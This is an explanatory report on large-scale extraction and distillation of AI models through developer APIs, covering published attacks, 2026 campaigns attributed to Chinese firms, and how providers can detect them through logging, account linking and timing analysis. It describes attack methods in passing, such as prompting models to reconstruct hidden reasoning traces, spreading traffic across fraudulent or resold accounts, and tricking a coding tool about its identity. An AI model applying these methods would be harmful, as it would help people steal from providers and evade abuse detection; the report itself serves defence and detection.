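# Detecting large-scale extraction through AI developer APIs, and proposals to require it

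## What extraction through an AI API is

Extraction is the systematic querying of a hosted AI model to copy its abilities, its parameters, or data it memorised during training. Those doing it send queries through the provider's application programming interface (API) and keep the answers, without direct access to the computers the model runs on. An API is the channel through which a developer's software passes text to a model and gets an answer back. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2016, when the targets were small statistical classifiers. By 2026 the targets were large language models, and the subject had reached the US Senate.

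### How developers use a hosted model

A developer who wants to build on a model such as Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, opens an account and receives an API key, a secret string of characters. The developer's software sends the key with every request, along with a prompt and some settings. Anthropic uses the key to identify the account and sends back the model's text. Most providers charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one.

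Providers also cap how much a customer can use. Anthropic's documentation page *Rate limits* sets a monthly spending ceiling for each organisation of $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale, with separate arrangements for the largest customers. It also limits requests and tokens per minute. The standard request limits for the models on the page range from 1,000 to 13,000 a minute, depending on the tier and the model. Sending 1,000 requests a minute around the clock would total 1.44 million a day, though a small customer would hit the spending ceiling long before that. New organisations may start with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention. Because the ceilings apply to each organisation separately, someone who controls a hundred apparently separate organisations has a hundred allowances.

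Customers can send work that can wait as batch jobs, submitting a large set of requests at once and collecting the results later. Anthropic's *Batch processing* says that a batch can contain up to 100,000 requests and that most batches finish within an hour. It lists bulk text generation among the intended uses. Anthropic's *Introducing the Message Batches API* put the price at half that of ordinary calls. Customers can also use the same models through cloud platforms such as Amazon's. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic rather than AWS manages the rate limits.

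So sending a great many queries is a normal thing to do, and providers sell products designed for it.

### Parameters, memorised data and abilities

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that simple models can be copied with few queries. Some of the targets were logistic regressions, which take a list of *d* numbers **x** and return a confidence *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)). To copy one, an attacker needs to find the *d* weights in **w** and the constant β. Rearranging gives **w**·**x** + β = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each answer supplies one linear equation, and *d* + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns. On Amazon's service, 650 queries produced a copy of a digit-recognition model that agreed with the original on every input tested. Copying a decision tree on the service BigML required a different method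 and 4,013 queries. The researchers had trained the targets themselves, in their own accounts. For some kinds of model, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries when they assumed the service returned only labels, without confidence values.

Nobody has shown how to solve for a whole large language model in this way, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover one layer. It is the last layer, where the model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix **W** to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. Since *l* is much larger than *h*, the score lists all lie in a space of only *h* dimensions. Once an attacker has collected more than *h* lists, every further list is a combination of those. Counting the independent lists gives *h*, and a standard factorisation of the collected table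 gives **W**, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

The team recovered this matrix from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and learned that their internal widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Although the attack on ada cost only about $4, it took up to 20 million queries, because the API released only a few scores at a time and the researchers had to piece each list together. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and both OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond a single layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and finds that the answers can reveal a narrow sublayer there, but this is still far from copying a model.

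Some extraction instead targets training data that the model has memorised. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked the model behind ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After hundreds of repetitions it sometimes switched to other text, a small part of which came verbatim from its training data. The team counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. With $200 of queries they extracted more than 10,000 distinct examples, and 16.9% of the outputs they checked for personal information contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They extrapolated that a bigger budget would have yielded over ten times as much. The attack was specific to that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to address it before they published.

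A competitor usually wants to copy a model's abilities, which is done by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes a small example involving commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. The researchers bought embeddings from OpenAI for about $88 and from Cohere for about $68, trained their own model to reproduce them, and put the cost of the theft at under $300. Copying the abilities of a leading general-purpose model takes far more data. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 involved millions of exchanges.

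All of these attacks used many queries, but they depend on volume to different degrees. One lucky query can expose a memorised phone number, although extracting a large amount of data takes many. Parameter recovery needed millions of queries because of the way the API limited access to its scores, and providers could respond by restricting a couple of options that most customers never use. Distilling a broad ability requires many queries because each answer is a training example, and the student model needs a great many of them. A provider can't prevent distillation by removing a feature, because it relies on the answers themselves. The rest of this report therefore focuses mainly on distillation.

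### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary technique that uses a stronger "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash. She adds that academics commonly distil commercial models too, and that people largely accept this as long as the result does not compete with the original. Illicit distillation is the same process without the provider's permission, usually in breach of its terms of service.

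Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty computer programs. It first gathers thousands of broken programs to use as prompts, with enough variety in language and kind of fault to cover the ability. It may write some by hand, take others from public collections and have a model generate the rest. A script then sends each prompt to the teacher model and stores the answer with it.

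The company then filters the answers, because a student model also learns its teacher's mistakes. It removes refusals, duplicates and answers that break off halfway. With programs, it can also run each repaired version to see whether it works. Where no such automatic check exists, it might use another model to grade the answers.

The remaining prompts *x* and answers *y* form a training set. The company adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's answers more probable. The standard method minimises −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), a sum that falls as the student assigns higher probability to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The company then tests the student and can send the teacher more prompts of the kinds the student still handles poorly.

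Extractors can seek tasks and scores as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some wanted tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. One operation had Claude score work against a rubric. A detector built to look for question-and-answer collection could miss this scoring traffic.

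Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that many models write before a final answer, are especially valuable. A student model trained only on the final answer to a hard mathematics problem has very little to imitate. A trace also shows which approach the teacher model tried, where it checked its work and how it recovered from an error, so a single query can yield hundreds or thousands of tokens of useful training text. Many providers hide these traces or show only a summary. Anthropic found prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, and also found an attempt to reconstruct Claude's traces. Text produced this way may not match the original trace, but it may still be good enough to train on.

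### Exfiltration without a break-in

Security specialists use "exfiltration" to mean getting stolen data out of a victim's systems, normally after a break-in. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still updates, nevertheless has an entry called "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", where "inference" means running a trained model. The July 2026 release divides the entry into working out whether a given record was in the training data, reconstructing training data from a model's confidence scores, and "Extract AI Model". The description of "Extract AI Model" closely fits distillation. The adversary queries the model repeatedly, collects its outputs into a dataset, and uses them as labels to train a separate model that mimics it.

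The classification makes sense because MITRE sorts attacks by the adversary's aim, which here is to take something valuable. MITRE has a separate entry for how the adversary gained access, which it describes for this kind of attack as "legitimate access to the inference API". Taking a model or its data by conventional hacking has its own entry, "Exfiltration via Cyber Means".

Theft of model weights differs from extraction in what the thief gets. The weights are a file, which Toner says is probably several terabytes for today's leading models. Whoever has the file has the model, with all of its capabilities, and can modify it at will. Distillation cannot copy a model wholesale. The student model still needs its own architecture, computing power and other training data, though learning from the teacher model can speed up or skip certain phases of development. Toner thinks distillation gives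 Chinese developers at least some benefit, but finds the public evidence too thin to say how much. The defences also differ. A company can guard the weights by restricting who may open the file and watching for very large transfers. Those controls don't prevent extraction, which takes only the outputs that the company sells through its API.

### Detection rates, false alarms and ordinary-looking queries

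Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of real extraction cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Suppose a provider has 10,000 innocent accounts and 10 that work for an extraction campaign, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector will flag 9 of the 10 extraction accounts and 100 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in twelve will be correct, even though both rates sound good.

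For this reason, designers often fix the false-alarm rate first. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) defines the task as catching as much extraction as possible while keeping false alarms on innocent traffic below a chosen level. Each case is a traffic window, a batch of queries from one or more accounts that the provider tests together. Other detectors judge single queries or whole accounts, so the meaning of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the detector. If a detector judges each query on a service that handles a billion of them, false alarms on 1% of queries would mean ten million alarms.

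A deeper problem with judging queries one at a time is that there is often nothing wrong with them. Liu and colleagues note that published extraction methods use encyclopaedia-like text, reading-comprehension exercises and medical questions, which real customers also send. Anthropic gives an example prompt, modelled on ones it saw during the 2026 campaigns, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might write such a prompt, but the extraction was evident because variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

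The provider has to distinguish that pattern from legitimate customers' repetitive, high-volume requests. A retailer that wants descriptions for 100,000 products will send the same template 100,000 times, perhaps in a single discounted batch. Toner warns that many measures against illicit distillation are likely to flag legitimate activity as well.

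## Documented campaigns and what a detector has to catch

Most public knowledge of large extraction campaigns comes from the companies whose models were targeted. Anthropic has published the most detail, Google and OpenAI have each described a campaign, and in September 2026 three US security agencies published their own attributions. The providers keep the underlying traffic private, so outsiders can't check the counts, but the counts are specific enough to show what kind of traffic a detector would have had to pick out.

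### The February 2026 disclosures

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the campaigns broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

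Anthropic's evidence differed by company. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product roadmap. That campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that industry partners had seen some of the same actors, but it published only descriptions of this evidence.

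OpenAI made a related complaint to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Also in February, Google's threat-intelligence team described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. A single customer can put roughly that many requests into one batch job on Anthropic's platform.

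### Alibaba and the campaigns of spring and summer

Anthropic told US senators in a June letter that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, had made nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's summary in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

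Both counts cover the weeks from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all the exchanges in the June letter fell within the later count's period, that count would still include another 122 million. If those all came after 5 June, Alibaba's traffic more than tripled, from about 640,000 exchanges a day to about 2.2 million. Anthropic did not reconcile the two figures, and it may instead have later found spring traffic that it had missed in June.

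Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba turned the results into training data for three versions of Qwen. The campaign used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Xiaomi. A network of colluding accounts may therefore serve several customers of the same proxy reseller.

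The September account covers seven Chinese companies. Besides Alibaba's total, Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July to Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), and over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April to Xiaomi. It gave no exchange counts for SenseTime or MiniMax.

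These totals include work other than collecting answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured. It also ran a campaign against another American company's model, using Claude mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic would have seen only the grading in its own traffic, while the other company would have seen only the questions.

### OpenAI's July case

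The campaign against OpenAI was far smaller and much harder to detect from individual accounts. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company traced low-level activity back to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a common extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

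OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the users got the model itself to reproduce reasoning traces that OpenAI returns only in encrypted form. They did not break the encryption or access stored conversations. Anthropic reported the same general method in the Moonshot and DeepSeek campaigns. Eight outside researchers also demonstrated a version of it. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, their work suggested that Moonshot may have used such a method and also implicated a Z.ai model.

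OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and was unsure whether the rest was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

### The US agencies' attribution

The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September account. Anthropic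 also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies give more detail about models and abilities than about accounts. They say StepFun used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. According to CyberInsider's summary of the advisory, Z.ai had also taken billions of tokens from two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026.

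The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list can't be right as it stands. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 appeared in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or combined evidence from different periods.

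The agencies' finding about Moonshot's newest model also goes beyond what Anthropic has published. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The agencies repeated this in September. That same month, Anthropic said its high-confidence attributions concerned campaigns against its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards. The government may have evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish.

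### How little each account sends

Dividing the published totals by the published numbers of accounts gives a rough average of each account's activity. The results are rounded, and several of the published figures are minimums.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | Not given | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
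| Alibaba (June letter) | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 a day |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 a day |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 a day |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 a day |
| OpenAI's July case | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 a day |

Anthropic's lowest standard limit is 1,000 requests a minute. Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent fewer requests than that in the whole day. An alarm set at 1,000 requests a day would miss the average account in every row of the table, but would flag a retailer that submits one large batch of product descriptions.

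Some accounts are used more heavily than the averages suggest. Anthropic said in February that Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each. Zhipu's 273 accounts would have averaged about 1,100 requests a day each if they handled all 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company over those ten days. A per-account limit would catch operators who are careless or short of accounts, but it would push others to buy more, which the resale market makes easy.

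In OpenAI's case, each user sent about four matching prompts in two days, so a typical user's volume was hardly unusual. The users were connected by the content of their prompts, and a provider has to compare requests across thousands of accounts to see that.

### How the traffic reaches the provider

Fraudulent accounts are the most direct route. Operators open them with false identities and stolen or virtual payment cards. They may instead use API keys stolen from real companies, so the extraction appears in a legitimate customer's account. Anthropic found in February that operators most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups.

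Many companies leave account creation to proxy resellers, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". These resellers sell access to American models where the providers don't offer it. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Most of such a network's traffic may be ordinary work by people who can't buy Claude where they live, so the traffic as a whole can look normal even when one customer is running an extraction campaign.

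Operators also reach models through cloud platforms and model aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that aggregators automatically obscure information about the original user, and that operators switch routes when a provider blocks one. They also describe bulk purchases of premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. To the provider, a shared subscription looks like one very busy person, so the agencies recommend comparing usage with the type of subscription.

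A customer's nationality is also not enough to identify extraction. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a *Financial Times* finding that OpenAI and Google supply AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those sales are legal. OpenAI bars access from inside China but allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its services from approved countries. An account that openly belongs to Alibaba may therefore be an ordinary paying customer of OpenAI or Google. The provider has to judge what the customer does with the answers, which it mostly can't see.

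Relayed requests are even harder to detect because real people wrote them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least part of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi gave its users its own model's answers but saved their sessions and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi launched a free trial of one of its models partly to collect such sessions, because most of the replaying began as the trial was ending.

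This traffic is as varied as real use. One of Moonshot's relayed customers was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, whose code included live passwords. A detector that looks for repeated templates or suspiciously even coverage of a subject could find nothing wrong with that engineer's requests. Better clues would be links among the accounts, or any text that the relaying company adds to each request. Inspecting relayed traffic also raises a privacy problem, because the provider reads the confidential material of people who never chose to use its service.

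A company can train on purchased transcripts without querying the provider itself. SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to harvest conversations, which is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

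Purchased transcripts therefore never appear as bulk querying by the company that uses them. Relayed and replayed requests can add up to millions, but they don't look like a script working through a list of questions either. A provider cannot find the buyer of transcripts in its API logs, but it can look for unauthorised resale and may learn the rest from informants or from the behaviour of the finished model.

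### How much data distillation needs

The size of a useful training set determines how quickly a provider has to act, and two results from 2025 show how widely that size can vary. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 50%, without any extra technique applied when the model answered. DeepSeek legitimately distilled its own R1 model into smaller Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. The 32-billion-parameter version scored about 73% on the same competition, compared with 47% for a model of that size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

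*s1* first collected Gemini's answers to about 59,000 questions, then selected the best 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A provider watching the API would have seen all 59,000. The base model was already strong, so the examples probably did more to teach it to use existing abilities than to give it new ones. A company that wants broad skill at programming, tool use and long tasks will need many more examples.

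Even so, these amounts are small compared with the campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic would have produced 800,000 responses in about six and a half hours. If the 15,000 users OpenAI had flagged by 28 July had sent four prompts each, they would have collected about 60,000 responses, as many as the whole *s1* pool. A detector that needs a week of traffic may correctly identify who is extracting data, but only after they have collected the useful data.

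Campaigns yield fewer training examples than exchanges, because a single coding task can take dozens of exchanges and operators throw away many of the answers they collect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report therefore look modest for a general-purpose model, though they might be plenty for one narrow skill. More recently, Anthropic reported that distillation in its own research brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had taken, but it did not say how many fewer.

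### How much distillation explains

Kratsios has argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, April 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

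The agencies base their claim about strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the data, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The September numbers strengthen the case that extraction was large, but they do little to fill the evidence gap that Toner pointed out to the Senate.

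A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies and officials have recast as intellectual property theft and a threat to national security. Elon Musk's testimony in a federal court in California gives this view some support. He said that his company xAI had "partly" used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok, and that AI companies generally do the same. But widespread use doesn't answer the complaint about stolen payment cards and false identities, or excuse sending customers' conversations to another company without telling them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

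Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these accusations, because Moonshot's Kimi and other Chinese models are free or cheap alternatives to their own. Anthropic has also long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. In February it argued that Chinese progress doesn't prove the restrictions have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models. If that is right, it strengthens the case for a policy that also protects Anthropic's market position. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's claims about how important distillation is. There is less reason to doubt that large, coordinated campaigns took place, since OpenAI and Google have reported such campaigns against their own models and the agencies name most of the same companies.

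### Cases a detector must handle

- A few hundred accounts that each send hundreds or thousands of requests, as Zhipu's did.
- Thousands of accounts that each send a handful of requests, where only the shared content or the links between accounts give the campaign away.
- A proxy reseller whose accounts mix one company's extraction with the everyday work of unrelated customers.
- A stolen API key or shared subscription, where the account is real and some of its traffic may be too.
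- Requests that real users wrote and another company relayed or replayed.
- Grading, cleaning and task-writing, as well as the collection of answers.
- A campaign that changes accounts within hours of a ban, or changes target within a day of a new model's release.

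## Keeping records and linking accounts

A provider can compare accounts only on information it has kept. OpenAI traced its July case back to activity 27 days before it fully disrupted the campaign, and a one-week log would not have covered that activity. Providers have to decide what to record, and for how long, before they know which customers will matter.

The same records help against other kinds of abuse. Toner treats illicit distillation as one form of misuse alongside cyberattacks and scams, and advised the Senate to favour countermeasures that also work against other threats. Customers also have an interest in how abuse is detected. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to American water utilities, suggests that utilities ask AI suppliers how they detect account abuse.

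### What to record

| Record | What it can reveal | Reasonable retention |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details, identity checks, payment card, free credits and discounts | One person or card behind several accounts | Life of the account plus a year |
| Network address, hosting company, requesting software | Accounts that run from the same servers or script | Six months |
| Time of each request, tokens in and out, errors at the rate limit | Coordinated schedules and shared workloads | One year, reduced to hourly totals after 90 days |
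| Model and settings | Accounts that use the same settings or change model together | One year |
| Text of prompts and answers | The ability the customer is after | 30 days, longer for suspicious traffic |
| Embeddings of prompts | Similar requests in different words | 90 days |

The retention periods are estimates based on the campaigns already described. Anthropic's two counts of Alibaba's traffic run from late April to July, so a provider needs at least three months of account and timing data to see the whole of a campaign that long. Identity and payment records should outlast the account, because operators come back. A provider that banned a card in March can recognize it in September only if it still has the record.

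The provider doesn't need to keep the card number, because payment processors can supply a code that stays the same whenever the same card is used. A provider that makes its own codes should use a secret key, because ordinary hashing, which turns a number into a fixed scrambled string, gives little protection. Someone who knows the card issuer's six-digit prefix has only a billion possible sixteen-digit numbers to try, since the last digit is calculated from the others.

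API requests usually come from a server, so they reveal little about the user's own computer. The provider can still record the name and version of the requesting software, and details of how it opens an encrypted connection. Thousands of honest customers use the same popular software libraries, so a match on these details is weak evidence that two accounts are linked unless the combination is rare.

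The text of prompts is the most useful record and the hardest to justify keeping. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text, are a partial substitute. A provider can compare them to find variations on a template without searching the text itself. They take little storage, since an embedding of 1,000 numbers at two bytes each takes 2 kilobytes, and a billion of them would take 2 terabytes. But embeddings can expose the text they represent. John Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could reconstruct short passages from embeddings, often word for word, so a provider should protect embeddings as carefully as the prompts. It could instead store hashes of short runs of words, which reveal less about the content but miss paraphrased templates.

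### Accounts as a graph

Account linking is easier to reason about as a graph in which each account is a point, or node. If two accounts share an attribute, such as a payment card, the provider draws a line, or edge, between them and weights it by how strongly the match suggests a common operator. A cluster of accounts joined by heavily weighted edges is a candidate for human review.

One way to set the weights comes from record linkage, the statistical matching of census or hospital records that have no common identifier:

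weight = log₁₀ [ P(match | same operator) / P(match | different operators) ]

Suppose 20% of account pairs with the same operator share a payment card, compared with 0.02% of pairs with different operators. A shared card is then 1,000 times as likely when the operator is the same, so its weight (the base-10 logarithm of that ratio) is 3. If the signals are independent, the provider can add their weights.

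In this example, an extraction campaign runs accounts A, B and C, while D, E and F belong to unrelated developers who rent desks in one office building. The person who runs C works there too. Suppose a shared phone number also has a weight of 3, synchronised timing 1.5 (30 times as likely), matching software settings 1 (10 times) and the office network 0.5 (3 times). Before seeing any evidence, the provider puts the odds that two accounts share an operator at 1 to 10,000.

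| Accounts | What they share | Total weight | Odds of a common operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Payment card, timing | 4.5 | 3 to 1 |
| B and C | Phone number, timing | 4.5 | 3 to 1 |
| A and C | Timing | 1.5 | 1 to 333 |
| D and E | Office network, settings | 1.5 | 1 to 333 |
| Any other pair among C, D, E and F | Office network | 0.5 | 1 to 3,333 |

If the provider linked every pair with anything in common, all six accounts would form one cluster, because C connects the campaign to the office. Banning the whole cluster would cut off three innocent developers. With a minimum weight of 4, which corresponds to even odds, only the A–B and B–C links remain, so A, B and C form a cluster and D, E and F are left unlinked.

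The office network gets a low weight because many accounts use it. A network address that only two accounts have ever used would be much stronger evidence. Universities, mobile operators and commercial privacy services can put thousands of customers behind a few addresses, so the provider should weight each address separately.

Adding the weights can also mislead, because the signals are often related. Colleagues in one office share a network, keep the same hours and copy each other's software settings because they work together. If the provider counts these as three independent coincidences, it will overestimate the chance that one operator controls their accounts. It can avoid this by treating related signals as one, or by measuring how often they occur together among customers it knows to be separate.

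Even a correct link doesn't show extraction. If D, E and F were three teams at one company, with the same company card and software settings, each pair would score 4.5 and their accounts would pass the threshold. The provider would correctly conclude that they had a common operator, but businesses often keep separate accounts for separate products. The reviewer has to look at the requests sent from the accounts, and at whether the customer has been open about the connection.

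Stolen credentials cause a different error by linking a victim's account to the campaign. If the campaign opened account A with a card stolen from F, then A and F would share a card. That match has a weight of 3, which is below the threshold, but a coincidence in timing would raise the total over the threshold and add F to the campaign's cluster. A single false link can also join two large clusters. Providers can limit these errors by requiring each account to have strong links to several members of a cluster, though this would also exclude some real members. In the example, it would exclude A and C, which each have a strong link only to B.

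A provider can index its accounts by card, phone number and address, and compare only those that share at least one of these. It can't compare every pair of accounts at full scale, since the 25,000 in the Alibaba case alone would make about 312 million pairs. Anthropic said in February that it had built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it gave no figures for how often the tools link the wrong customers.

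### Timing, bans and new models

A provider should record request times precisely so that it can detect synchronised accounts like DeepSeek's. Anthropic interpreted those accounts' identical patterns and coordinated timing as load balancing, which spreads work across accounts to increase throughput and avoid detection. To look for this, a provider can count each account's requests per minute, subtract the usual daily pattern, and check which accounts' requests still rise and fall together. Without that subtraction, businesses in the same time zone would look coordinated.

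Colluding accounts may also take turns. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that operators pool premium accounts and use central systems to route requests according to availability and quotas. Such a system could use up one account's quota, then move to the next. The accounts would rarely be active at the same time, so a test for simultaneous activity would miss them. The provider should also look for accounts that repeatedly start just as others reach their limits.

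A ban gives the provider another chance to link accounts, because operators quickly switch to other accounts or routes. If 50 accounts lose access at noon and 50 quiet accounts start sending similar prompts at 12:05, the second group probably has the same operator. To spot this, the provider needs to log its own enforcement actions alongside customers' requests.

The release of a new model can also help link accounts, since a campaign may switch to it within a day, as MiniMax's did. Many honest developers switch just as quickly, so an early switch by one account means little. The evidence is stronger when hundreds of apparently unrelated customers switch within the same hour and keep sending the same kinds of prompt.

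These comparisons work only if the provider can search the records of all its products together. Anthropic found that Moonshot's use of several types of account made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. A company that stores subscriptions, API accounts and start-up credits in separate databases could miss a phone number that appears in all three.

A provider could also buy access from a suspected reseller, send a distinctive prompt through it and see which account delivers the prompt. This would give direct evidence about that account, but the prompt would never reach the provider if the reseller sent it to a cheaper model instead. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a paper by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, explains that some resellers make this substitution. It reports that proxy access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on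 a set of medical questions, while Google's own API scored about 84%.

### The usage signals in the September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions: comprehensive detection, subtle changes to the answers suspected distillers receive, and intelligence sharing between companies. Their detection advice covers anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and includes three usage patterns to monitor.

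The subscription-to-usage ratio is the value of a customer's usage at API prices divided by the price of its plan. A $200 monthly subscription with $4,000 of usage has a ratio of 20. One developer who runs coding agents all day might reach that, but a high ratio combined with activity at every hour and from many networks suggests that several people share the subscription.

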